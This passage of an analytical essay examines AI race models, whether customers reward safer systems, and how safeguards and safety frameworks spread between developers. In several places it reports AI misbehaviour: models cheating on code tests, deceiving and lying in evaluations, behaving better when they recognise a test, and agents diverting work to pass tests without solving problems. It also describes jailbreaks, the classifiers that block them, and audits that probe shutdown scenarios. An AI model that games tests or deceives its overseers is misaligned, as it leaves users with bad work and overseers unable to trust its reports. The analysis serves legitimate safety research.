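The choice between these assumptions matters a lot when a careful company enters. In the table's invented example, all three companies are equally capable. The two incumbents each have a 0.80 chance of being safe, and the entrant has a 0.95 chance.

| | Only the winner can cause a disaster | Any developer can cause a disaster |
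|---|---|---|
| Two incumbents at 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Entrant at 0.95, incumbents stay at 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.608 |
| Entrant at 0.95, incumbents fall to 0.725 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

If only the winner matters, the entrant wins a third of the time and raises overall safety to (0.80 + 0.80 + 0.95)/3, or 0.85. But the incumbents may cut back on safety to keep up with it, and once each has fallen to 0.725, the gain is gone. In general, if the entrant wins with probability *q*, it adds *q* times the difference between its safety and the incumbents'. The incumbents win the rest of the time, so they take away 1 − *q* times whatever safety they give up. Overall safety improves only if

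*incumbents' loss of safety < q/(1 − q) × (entrant's safety − incumbents' original safety)*

In the example, the limit is 0.5 × 0.15, or 0.075. It is lower for an entrant that is less likely to win.

If any developer can cause a disaster, the same entrant lowers overall safety from 0.64 to 0.608 before anyone reacts, because it adds its own 5% risk to the others'. To make the world safer, it would have to lead the two incumbents to improve from 0.80 to more than about 0.82 each, or drive one of them out of the race. If one left, the two remaining developers would have an overall safety of 0.80 × 0.95, or 0.76.

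### Helping the more careful developer

Jensen and colleagues' model does not let companies enter or leave the market, so it cannot directly show the effect of a new company. Instead, they halved the price of computing power for one of two established developers and calculated how both would respond.

In the main version, the careful developer is the one that believes safety is hard to achieve. The true value of *A*, the productivity of safety spending, is 10, and the careful developer knows this. Its rival believes *A* is higher, so it overestimates how much safety its spending produces. If the rival's error is large enough and only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the careful developer always gives a safer outcome than helping the rival. If the error is small, helping the rival can be better. Helping a developer that is only somewhat more careful often lowers overall safety.

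Helping the careful developer makes it more likely to win, and the benefit depends on how much safer it is than its rival. It also puts more pressure on the rival, which may move spending from safety to performance. In another invented example, help raises the careful developer's chance of winning from 50% to 60% and its safety stays at 0.95, but the rival lowers its own safety by 0.05 in response.

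| | Rival much less careful | Rival slightly less careful |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's safety | falls from 0.55 to 0.50 | falls from 0.90 to 0.85 |
| Overall safety before the help | 0.75 | 0.925 |
| Overall safety after the help | 0.77 | 0.91 |

The rival reacts the same way in both columns, by cutting safety. If it is much less careful than the other developer, the benefit of keeping it from winning outweighs the cut. When the two are similarly careful, it matters little which one wins, so the cut leaves society worse off.

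If any developer could cause a disaster, overall safety would fall in both columns, because the careful developer's safety would not matter more to the total if it won more often. Even if the careful developer used the help to become perfectly safe, it could not offset the rival's cut in safety. Jensen and colleagues likewise found that their result favouring the much more careful developer does not hold under this assumption.

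A developer can also be careful because it would mind a disaster more than its rival would, even if the two agree about how hard safety is. Helping the less careful developer is then often better. In one set of calculations, one developer minded a disaster twice as much as the other, and helping the less careful one gave a safer outcome at every level of the safety tax. The less careful developer cuts safety most under pressure, so relieving that pressure does more good, while the careful one gives up little safety even when it is behind. With different values for the productivity of spending, the result reversed when the safety tax was high. Anthropic may be careful for both reasons, since it considers it possible that safety is very hard and also professes concern for outsiders, so the model does not show whether helping Anthropic would make the industry safer.

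Giving a single developer enough help makes a disaster very unlikely, whichever developer gets it, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can put resources into safety. As the amount of help increases, though, the risk can rise before it falls. This gives some support to the view that a careful company does more good by leading, but only if its lead is large enough that its rivals give up. The American frontier companies are too close to one another for any of them to have such a lead. The result also assumes that developers want powerful AI only to beat their rivals. A developer that valued it for other reasons might keep pushing ahead after the others had dropped out.

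The size of the safety tax determines whether a close race is dangerous. When the tax is fairly high, helping the developer that is better at producing performance is safer than helping the weaker one, because evenly matched developers cut corners on safety. When the tax is low and any developer can cause a disaster, helping the weaker developer is safer, because both are willing to invest in safety unless one falls too far behind.

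Jensen and colleagues could not prove most of these results mathematically. Instead, they solved the model by computer for many combinations of parameter values and accepted a claim if it held in all of them. The developers in their model also value safety only because a disaster would lose them money or the prize. An organisation that cared about safety for its own sake, like the cautious public project in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, might respond differently.

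### When one of three developers slows down

Gan quantifies what happens when an established developer slows down alone. In the model, three developers go through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer spends 5% of its computing power on safety, chooses a share for capability research and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the future earnings of all three. Finishing earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize. A developer one year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55% of the time.

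The model's inputs are illustrative. Several come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a takeoff at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan assumed that full speed means putting half of all computing power into research, then set the value of a head start so that three racing developers would choose that share. The 18 months and the 75% are therefore assumptions, and Gan uses the model to show how they change under other conditions. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, though a takeoff at full speed should be more dangerous than a general estimate implies. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, the model cannot reproduce the assumed race.

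Under a common rule that maximised the three developers' joint earnings, the takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. The large difference comes from what a developer demands in return for waiting. A racing developer accepts one more month of delay only if this lowers the accumulated hazard of catastrophe by at least

*N r + κ(N − 1)π*

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future earnings, κ is the advantage from a month's head start, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to earn. With Gan's numbers, this comes to about 0.083. Under the common rule, the figure is simply *r*, or 0.0025, which is 33 times lower. A racing developer needs *N r* rather than *r* because it counts only a third of the hazard that its research creates for the three of them. The rest of the formula is its gain from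 taking the prize away from a rival, and this gain vanishes if all three move together.

Gan calculated what would happen if only one of these two forces were at work.

| What drives the developers | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| They compete for the prize and ignore the hazard to others | 50% | 75% |
| They only compete for the prize | 3.1% | 33% |
| They only ignore the hazard to others | 0.33% | 12% |
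| Neither, under a common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest for the prize from the full race closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the developers already count the whole hazard, removing the contest closes only a further 39% of the original gap. The average of the two is 65%. Removing the contest first has a larger effect because a developer that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much relative weight to everything it gains from speed. These figures assume that a takeoff at full speed has a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the chance is 25%, they fall to 69%, 20% and 44%.

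In the row with a 33% chance of catastrophe, every developer takes full account of the harm its research could do to the others. Even then, competition for the prize makes the race much more dangerous than a common rule would. Adding competitors also raises the chance of catastrophe, from 53% with two racing developers to 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

#### How far the others follow

Gan then held one developer to a lower research share and let the other two respond. All three start at 50%.

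| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | If all three had to use the lower share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

The rivals also slow down, but by less than the restrained developer. When one developer almost stops its research, risk falls by 27% as much as it would if the same limit applied to everyone. Most of this reduction comes from the restrained developer itself. Gan's formulas imply that the chance of catastrophe would have fallen to about 61% if the rivals had continued at 50%, so their slowdown accounts for only about 4 of the 18 percentage points by which it fell.

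Holding back also lowers a developer's own chance of winning the prize. By the same formulas, a developer that cuts its research to 0.06% reduces that chance from one in three to about 1%. If it cuts its research to 10%, it keeps a chance of about one in five, but its rivals barely slow down. A company's investors might accept the smaller cut. These figures apply only to a developer that was already racing. A careful newcomer would not remove any existing hazard by holding back.

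A careful developer might instead give its rivals better safety methods. In the model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if developers kept their research share the same. But because going fast is now less dangerous, racing developers raise that share from 50% to 61%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 66%. Their faster pace cancels about a quarter of the improvement.

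If every developer immediately published all its discoveries about capability, each developer's research would speed up everyone equally, and nobody could get ahead. Gan found that developers would then slow to the pace the common rule would set, even without that rule. In practice, developers could publish late or keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published. Anthropic's publication of safety techniques does not have this effect, because developers still compete on capability.

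### When a developer believes itself safer than its rival

In Gan's model, fear of catastrophe slows developers down, though not enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a situation where it has no such effect and can even make a careful developer hurry. Two developers are close to AGI. Whichever deploys it first pays a cost *I*. With probability π, which now stands for safety rather than the prize's share, the system is safe and brings its owner a value of *V*. Otherwise, it causes a catastrophe that costs each developer *D*. If the winner takes everything, a developer can expect

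*if it deploys first: πV − (1 − π)D − I*

*if its rival deploys first: −(1 − π)D*

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it does not affect the comparison. The developer does better by going first whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose the system is safe with probability 80%, deployment costs 10, a catastrophe costs each developer 100 and a safe system is worth 20. Deploying first has an expected value of −14, and letting the rival deploy has an expected value of −20, so the developer deploys even though it expects a loss. Deploying first has a positive expected value only if a safe system is worth more than 37.5, but it is better than letting the rival deploy once a safe system is worth more than 12.5. The "suicide region" in this example is the range between those two values. If a catastrophe cost 1,000 instead of 100, the upper limit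 would rise to 262.5 and the lower limit would stay the same.

A developer that believes itself safer than its rival has a further reason to go first, because it expects to prevent a more dangerous deployment. The paper calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium":

*D × (own probability of safety − rival's probability of safety)*

If the developer believes its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has 80%, the premium is 100 × 0.1, or 10. This offsets the entire expected loss from deployment, so the developer would want to go first even if a safe system earned it nothing. The premium increases with *D*, so the developer most worried about catastrophe can also be the most eager to deploy. A small disaster that made it more worried would make it deploy sooner.

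A developer that hurries because it believes its system is safer may be right to do so, since everyone is better off if the safer system is deployed first when someone is about to deploy. But safety in this model increases with research time, so a developer that hurries loses the safety advantage that justified hurrying. Two developers can also each believe they are the safer one and both speed up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* interprets public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples of this reasoning, though Amodei denies that a "race to the top" means this.

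The result changes if both developers agree about which of them is safer. In the example, the less safe developer would expect −14 from deploying first and −10 from waiting, so it would let the safer one deploy first. It would try to deploy first only if a safe system were worth more than 25, twice the previous threshold. A developer could therefore slow a rival down with evidence that convinces the rival it is less safe, whereas private confidence in its own methods only speeds up the developer itself.

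### What decides whether rivals slow down or speed up

The harm from a catastrophe has no effect in the preemption model because a developer cannot prevent anything by waiting when its rival will deploy anyway. The harm matters when both can wait. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, two firms avoid the danger altogether by staying within the safety threshold as it advances.

In one of their examples, a firm with a small lead has just reached the threshold. If it keeps racing, its expected future profit is 0.345 per unit of current income. If it slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival keeps racing, it gets slightly less, 0.340. But if the rival also slows down after catching up, their formulas give the leader about 0.37. Whether slowing down is worthwhile therefore depends on what the rival does next. When the danger is greater, a brief slowdown raises the leader's expected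 profit even if the rival never stops racing.

The rival must also respond soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh considered firms that keep new models private for a fixed time before release. At intermediate levels of danger, both firms can hold back only if this delay is short, because a longer delay lets a firm build a large lead before its rival finds out.

The others' response also depends on how large the prize is compared with what each developer would earn without winning. Gan found that when one of *N* equal developers slows down a little, the others slow down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times that amount. With two developers, this is always true. With three, the prize must be more than three times as large, and with four, more than eight times. If it is smaller, the others speed up. When a competitor slows down, the others' chances of winning rise, and each extra month of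 speed improves those chances more, which encourages them to speed up. But they also have more to lose in a catastrophe, which encourages them to slow down, and this effect is stronger when the prize is larger. A larger prize still doesn't help overall, because it makes every developer race faster to begin with.

In the preemption model, a larger payoff for second place encourages restraint more directly. In the example with equal safety, if the follower received 40% of a safe system's value, a developer would wait until such a system was worth 62.5, instead of 12.5, before trying to deploy first. At 62.5, deployment is also worthwhile for the two developers combined. AI companies do earn money from second place, which weakens the case for treating their race as winner-takes-all. Nobody knows whether they still would after one of them reached AGI.

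These results all assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and the player who had gone further won a large prize. Winners risked losing all their earnings, and the risk rose with how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

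The strongest pattern was that players responded to each other. For a player who was level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were almost twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players whose opponents had chosen Safe were more likely to move towards Safe. Players who were behind tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, although this result was weaker and depended on how the researchers analysed the data. The data did not support the researchers' predictions that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, or that attitudes to risk would explain their choices.

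These patterns tentatively suggest that a careful competitor can lead others to be careful. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that the analysis does not establish cause and effect. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, unlike a catastrophe that harms everyone. If AI companies did behave like the participants, the effect of a careful company would depend partly on its position. It would set a good example in any position, and rivals ahead of it would also feel secure. But rivals behind it would experience falling behind, which went with more risk-taking in the experiment.

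Real companies' reactions are harder to interpret. OpenAI's delays came around the time of Anthropic's in November 2026 and might have been a response to a careful rival, but the attack on Hugging Face had also given OpenAI a reason to slow down regardless of what Anthropic did.

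## Whether customers reward safer systems

A careful competitor could also put pressure on its rivals by winning their customers, which most of the race models leave out. The strength of this pressure depends on which kinds of safety buyers will pay for.

### When demand pays for safety

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to summarise patients' records, and two developers offer one. The cheaper system omits an important allergy in one summary out of 1,000. The other does so in one out of 4,000, but costs more because its developer tests it more thoroughly.

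Three conditions must hold before the hospital will pay for that testing. First, the omissions must hurt the hospital itself, as they do when patients sue. Second, the hospital must be able to tell before buying that one system makes fewer of them. Third, the safer system must be a real alternative that does the job about as well, at a price the hospital can afford, and switching to it must remove the danger. Some kinds of safety meet these conditions much better than others.

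| Kind of safety | Does the customer suffer the harm? | Can the customer see the difference before buying? | Does switching remove the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Yes | Mostly, by trying both systems | Yes |
| Data protection | Yes | Partly, from the developer's promises | Yes, for data not yet shared |
| Resistance to misuse | Seldom | Partly, from published tests | No, because the misuser can pick another system |
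| Staying under human control | Only as one victim among many | Hardly | No, because other people's systems remain |

Customer demand can even discourage developers from making their systems resistant to misuse. A person who wants help with a weapon looks for the system with the weakest safeguards. Other customers notice a safeguard mainly when it wrongly blocks a harmless request, and they see this as a lack of capability.

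When the risk is loss of control, a customer may be willing to pay far less for safety than it is worth to everyone affected. Suppose a runaway system would cost each of 10,000 firms $1,000, and one firm could lower the chance of this by 1 in 1,000 by buying a safer model. That would save the firm $1 on average and all the firms together $10,000, but the firm would pay at most $1 extra for the safer model.

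Customers can still unintentionally pay to protect strangers, because one method may serve several purposes. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) reports that many businesses believe it is harder to make Claude reveal company secrets, produce hate speech or explain how to build a biological weapon. Businesses mostly worry about their secrets and reputation, but the same safeguards also protect the public from the weapon. This overlap ends where protecting customers and protecting the public require different work. For example, Anthropic also removes some papers on dangerous viruses from Claude's training data, which does nothing to keep a customer's secrets.

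### Hidden quality and the marginal buyer

Two classic results in economics explain how a market can supply too little safety even when customers want it. In 1970, George Akerlof used the second-hand car market to show what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't.

Suppose half the AI assistants for sale are careful and half are careless. A careful one is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 80 to provide, while a careless one is worth 50 and costs 40. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, 75. Careful developers lose 5 on each sale, so they leave the market or become careless. Buyers then pay at most 50, although they would have paid 90 for an assistant they knew to be careful.

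Guarantees, brand names and experience can solve this problem, but experience helps only with frequent faults. If one assistant fails once in 20 tasks and another once in 40, a customer who gives each 1,000 tasks a year will see about 50 faults from the first and 25 from the second. If they instead fail once in 10,000 tasks and once in 20,000, about 90% of the first assistant's customers and 95% of the second's will see no fault all year, so hardly anyone could learn from experience which is safer.

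Michael Spence showed in 1975 that a seller may choose the wrong quality even when buyers can see it perfectly. A seller that charges everyone the same price pays most attention to its marginal buyers, those closest to not buying, because they limit how much it can charge. Suppose a developer has 50 hospitals and 50 small firms as customers. A new safeguard costs 8 per customer and is worth 20 to each hospital and 5 to each firm. The firms are the marginal buyers, and the developer earns too much from them to lose them. It can therefore raise its price by only 5, so it doesn't add the safeguard, although the average customer values it at 12.5.

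If the hospitals were the ones hesitating to buy, the developer might instead add safeguards whose drawbacks outweighed their benefits to its customers as a whole. A developer can reduce the problem by selling separate versions, such as a business plan with stronger data protection. A rival that balances safety and capability differently can also serve the hospitals. This is a good argument for having several developers, but it applies only to kinds of safety that buyers can see and benefit from.

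### What consumers would pay for

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. In each of six questions, respondents chose one of two imaginary subscription plans or neither. The plans varied in price, whether people reviewed users' conversations, whether the developer trained models on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

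Zou put a dollar value on each feature by comparing its effect on respondents' choices with the effect of price. Respondents were 11.6 percentage points more likely to choose a plan without human review, and about one point less likely to choose a plan for each extra dollar it cost per month. Zou estimated that users would pay $11.20 a month to avoid human review, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers, and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. For highly sensitive tasks, the estimate for avoiding human review rose to $15.24.

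Respondents in the experiment chose between imaginary plans and knew exactly how each would treat their data. Real customers often lack this information. About 60% of the respondents did not know whether their own assistant trained on their conversations. More than 80% were concerned about how developers used their data, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Knowing the training policy was a stronger predictor of protective steps, such as deleting their history, than an extra point of concern on a five-point scale. Many customers apparently want data protection but can't tell which developers offer it.

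*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that people worried as much about inaccurate answers as about misuse of personal information. Average concern about each was around 73 on a scale with a midpoint of 50. Most respondents would not share personal data in return for a better chatbot.

An AI assistant can be trusted more than its rivals and still have a smaller market share. In Zou's survey, 59% of the people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT trusted Claude more, as did 66% of those who ranked both Claude and Gemini. Claude was the main assistant for only 7% of users, compared with 58% for ChatGPT and 25% for Gemini. Claude was among the three most trusted assistants for 76% of its users and 41% of people who had heard of it but did not use it. Zou could not tell whether using Claude makes people trust it or people who already trust it are more likely to try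 it. The experiment also did not measure what people would pay to prevent misuse or loss of control.

### What business buyers pay for

Businesses have more money at stake than most consumers and can test several systems before choosing one. Amodei told Kahn that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and what businesses want. A manager at Salesforce, a business software company, said customers in finance and health care had pushed the company towards Anthropic because they thought Anthropic's model was more secure.

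Kahn nevertheless concluded that Claude was winning business customers largely because it did better at tasks they cared about, especially writing software. The design company Figma chose Claude for the quality of its code, and Microsoft chose it for work on spreadsheets and presentations. Even when Anthropic's managers talked about trust, they often meant reliability. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, described the customer's question as "Does the model do what you asked it to do?"

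The market shares are also uncertain. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated from a survey that Anthropic had about a third of the business market in 2025, ahead of OpenAI with 25% and Google with about 20%. OpenAI disputed these figures. According to data the companies gave investors, Anthropic had $3.1 billion in revenue from businesses that build its models into their own products, and OpenAI had $2.9 billion.

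Anthropic's revenue was on course to grow more than tenfold in 2025, but this doesn't prove that customers pay for safety. Claude also led most public coding tests for much of that period, and Amazon made it easy for customers of its large cloud service to use Claude. Rivals' models were considerably cheaper, but Kahn found that most businesses would pay more for slightly better accuracy, so customers may have paid Anthropic's higher prices for accuracy rather than safety. The revenue figures also don't show whether new customers switched from a less careful developer or had not used AI before. A better test would compare sales of two systems that cost the same and perform equally well but differ in safety, or track a developer's sales after a safety failure that didn't affect performance.

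Amodei has described safety as a commercial burden. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that he said in an interview that Anthropic's safety work made the commercial pressure on the company "even harder." This is consistent with what he told Kahn if some of the safety work attracts customers and the rest is a commercial burden.

### A product feature or an ethical label

Alignment is how closely an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people want from it. Whether buyers will pay for it depends partly on whether it is more like an ordinary product feature or an ethical label. People who buy fair-trade coffee pay extra to help strangers, but people who buy a well-aligned assistant benefit themselves, because it does not lie to them or steal from them. Buyers who cannot judge the evidence of alignment themselves might rely on a government testing institute, as they rely on others to check medicines.

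The counterargument is that the most dangerous misalignment might never appear in everyday work. A capable system could behave well for its customers and misbehave only when the stakes were high or nobody was watching. Customers would then have to take experts' word that another system was safer, and many might pay little for that assurance.

Events in 2025 gave some support to each side. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) recalled that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat on tests of its code, that OpenAI's o1 was often deceptive in evaluations, and that its o3 lied a lot. Many people used such models anyway because they were very capable. Developers later reduced these faults, which is consistent with customers having complained, but they also had other reasons to do so.

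A serious failure might also put customers off AI altogether instead of sending them to a safer rival. Anthropic can show a client that Claude solves a problem ChatGPT can't. But if ChatGPT blackmailed a client, Anthropic would struggle to show that Claude never would, because such failures are rare in any system.

Whether lost customers switch to a rival or give up AI affects how much a developer will spend on safety. Suppose there are four equal developers, and one can spend $4 million on a precaution that prevents an expected $10 million in lost sales. If the lost customers would all go to its rivals, the developer saves the full $10 million and takes the precaution. If they would give up AI, and the loss would fall equally on all four developers, it saves only $2.5 million and doesn't take the precaution, even though the four together would have gained $6 million.

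Advertising safety could make customers think of danger. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, compared Anthropic with airlines, which by the 1930s had learned to keep any hint of danger out of their advertisements, including mountains, night flights and maintenance work. Gioino argued that Amodei's warnings reassured investors and business buyers but led the general public to associate all AI companies with danger. One of Anthropic's television advertisements opened with a burning house and later showed rows of tombstones, while a voice asked, "Can AI be trusted?"

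Gioino offered no evidence that the advertisement changed what anyone bought. A Quinnipiac poll cited in the same article found that more than three-quarters of Americans trusted AI only rarely or sometimes, but their use of it kept rising. In Zou's survey, between 35% and 37% of each major assistant's users said they trusted AI in general. General distrust therefore seems to have little effect on which developer customers choose.

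### Whether competition has already made models safer

The optimistic view is that competition has already improved alignment, whatever customers say in surveys. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, Rinehart (2026) argued that pressure to release new models gave developers powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. Rinehart drew on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought societies discover what is safe by trying things and correcting their mistakes. On this view, stopping development would also stop people from learning how to make AI safe.

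Rinehart's main evidence was a set of automated audits, in which misalignment fell sharply during 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made progress, but he called xAI "a different story altogether".

Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, explained that in these audits researchers give an auditing agent a scenario to investigate, such as one where the model under test faces shutdown unless people come to harm. The agent tries to make the model misbehave, and a separate model judges the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did much better than Anthropic's models from May, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November, did better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

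Anthropic ran these audits on its own models and its rivals', and also used them to guide its alignment work. When a developer trains towards a test, the score can improve more than the behaviour it is meant to measure. A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Leike's team found and removed training data that made Opus 4.5 prone to this, and the finished model recognised tests less often and behaved better. Leike could not say how much the problem affected other companies' models, and he called the audits very imperfect but the best measure available.

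Even if the scores are accurate, competition may not have caused the improvement. xAI competed in the same market but did not match the others' progress. Leike's explanation emphasised how well simple changes to training worked. Anthropic almost eliminated one group of harmful behaviours with some new examples and training exercises. Developers had reason to adopt such easy methods even without pressure from customers, and neither Leike nor Rinehart showed that customers had abandoned the models with worse scores.

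The improvement in alignment may also be too small. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agreed that more capable models were also better aligned by several measures, but argued that alignment was not improving enough to match the higher stakes. Rinehart also left open whether alignment could keep pace with capability. About three months after his essay appeared, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so better audit scores had not ruled out a serious failure.

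Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argued that current models tend to pursue apparent success at a task, and that this would eventually be catastrophic if left unsolved. Customers are poorly placed to correct this because they often judge a system by whether it appears to have succeeded, so they may reward a model for work that looks right but is wrong.

### When an AI system works against its owner

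A firm loses useful work when its AI system spends effort on appearing to succeed. Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asked in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* whether this loss could restrain such behaviour. Pinter studied how market prices affect what AI agents do, and left firms' choices between rival AI suppliers to future research.

In the model, a firm gives computing capacity to an AI agent and cannot directly control how the agent uses it. The agent puts an amount *a* into useful work and diverts the rest, *b*, to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test of its software without solving the real problem. It chooses the split that maximises

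*m × Π(a) + f(b)*

where Π is the firm's profit, *m* is the share of that profit people can expect to keep, and *f* is the agent's reward from the unauthorised task. The agent stops diverting capacity when one more unit would add as much to its expected profit term as to its reward.

Prices restrain diversion because useful AI work becomes more valuable as agents divert capacity away from it. Diversion also reduces firms' demand for workers, which lowers wages and makes the remaining useful AI work still more profitable. With the numbers in Pinter's main illustration, the formulas imply that halving useful capacity raises the profit from one more unit by 74%, compared with 59% if wages stayed the same.

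Diversion also makes a common loss, an event that destroys part of every firm's income, more likely. Pinter cites the attack on Hugging Face as an example of one firm's agents harming another firm. The prospect of a common loss lowers *m* but not *f*, because an agent is rewarded for passing a test whatever happens later. This makes useful work less attractive, so agents divert even more. In the same illustration, the economy can settle with agents diverting either about 3% or about 87% of capacity, depending on what they expect other agents to do. This feedback would disappear if a common loss reduced an agent's reward as much as it reduced profits.

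#### The gap between private and social returns

Each firm chooses how much AI capacity to install based on its own profit, and treats wages and the common risk as fixed. But when all firms install more, wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and encourages agents to divert more. The additional diversion makes a common loss more likely, and this higher risk encourages still more diversion.

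In Pinter's example, the last unit of capacity benefits its owner by 0.200, which equals its cost, but benefits society by only about 0.141. Society would do best with 14% less capacity than firms choose. This result holds only if agents divert some capacity and the feedback from risk is weak enough that an increase in diversion doesn't cause an even larger one. If owners could prevent diversion completely, the gap would disappear.

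With two industries, firms can also invest too little in AI. Suppose people need both software and devices, and each is made by a different industry. If device makers install more AI, devices become plentiful and software becomes relatively scarce. The price of software rises, which draws the software industry's AI agents back to useful work, and total diversion can fall. This exception disappears when people can easily substitute one product for the other.

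Firms can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for bad work. Pinter found that firms do not always buy too little of it, because wages rise when every firm verifies more, which removes part of the benefit. But in the one-industry model, people would be better off if all firms moved a little spending from AI capacity to verification, because agents would divert less without any initial loss of useful production.

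The same gap would affect a firm's choice of supplier. A firm would pay more for a model that wasted less of its capacity. But its purchase would barely change the risk everyone shares, so it would have little reason to pay for reducing that risk unless the law made it liable for harm to others.

Pinter had no measurements of how much capacity real agents divert, so he asked four language models for three sets of estimates each. Their central estimates implied diversion of 1% to 7% and a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a common loss in a year. All 12 sets produced a single outcome with low diversion, but some of the models' more pessimistic scenarios implied a chance of a common loss as high as 83%.

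## How safety methods and policies spread between rivals

Even where customers give developers little reason to be careful, rivals may copy a more careful developer's methods or policies.

A new safety method, like the new brakes in the taxi example, moves the trade-off curve for every developer that adopts it. A policy, such as a promise to test each model for dangerous abilities before release, only commits the developer to a point on the curve. A rival that copies the policy spends money or time on it, so it needs an outside reason. Recruits may prefer companies with the policy, regulators may ask why only one company has it, or researchers may publish unflattering comparisons.

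### A safeguard that became cheap

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers show how a safety tax can fall. Each classifier is a separate AI model that checks users' prompts and the main model's answers, and blocks exchanges about subjects such as making chemical weapons. Anthropic's researchers list the allowed and forbidden subjects, use a language model to turn the list into many example conversations, and train the classifier on them. The hardest prompts to block are jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its rules.

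The first version stopped jailbreaks but refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power to be practical. Sharma, Tong and colleagues described a better one in *Constitutional Classifiers*, published early in 2025. In a test with 10,000 artificially generated jailbreaks, the share that worked fell from 86% to 4.4%. Claude refused 0.38 percentage points more of its ordinary users' requests and needed 23.7% more computing power to run. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a new design needed only about 1% more computing power and refused 0.05% of ordinary requests.

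Much of the saving came from checking in two stages. The main model already produces large sets of internal numbers as it reads a conversation. A tiny program called a probe checks those numbers for signs of danger, which takes almost no extra computing, and passes only suspicious conversations to a full classifier. If the full classifier adds 50% to the computing a conversation needs but runs on only 2% of conversations, it adds 1% overall. A false alarm from the probe leads to a little extra computing rather than a refusal, so the researchers can make the probe very sensitive.

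A developer that spends $10 billion a year on computing power to serve its customers would pay nearly $2.4 billion for the 2025 classifier and about $100 million for the 2026 one. Even a developer with no special concern for the public might pay the smaller sum to avoid a scandal or a lawsuit.

Rivals use safeguards similar to Anthropic's, but the dates do not show that they copied them. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it already checked for biological misuse in two stages: a fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model judged whether they were dangerous. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* in the same month that Anthropic published its two-stage design, and Google had by then put such probes into its products. Anthropic had published early results in 2025 on reusing a model's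 internal numbers, so some influence is likely. But three companies with the same problem and the same research literature would also likely have found similar answers on their own.

Anthropic has also given away Petri, which runs the automated behaviour audits behind the alignment scores that Rinehart cited. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Hands Petri to Meridian Labs*, the tool went in May to a new nonprofit that evaluates AI agents independently of any developer. A rival might distrust scores from a competitor's own test, but would have less reason to if an outside group ran the test. Petri could help both channels, since developers can use it to find faults and outsiders can use it to compare companies.

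Safety methods that take few resources can spread without anyone's goodwill, but they may reduce risk by less than they could. In Gan's model, developers responded to a better safety method by going faster, which cancelled about a quarter of the benefit. A safeguard that continues to take a lot of resources will spread only if developers have some reason to accept that burden, which policies can provide.

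### Safety frameworks

The clearest example of a policy that spread is the safety framework, a document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, after consulting the nonprofit evaluator now called METR. In it, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do.

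Two independent groups have compared the companies. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the companies' safety frameworks against risk-management practices from other dangerous industries. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, graded each company's safety practices as a whole.

| Developer | First framework | Months after Anthropic | SaferAI score, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute grade, July and December 2025 |
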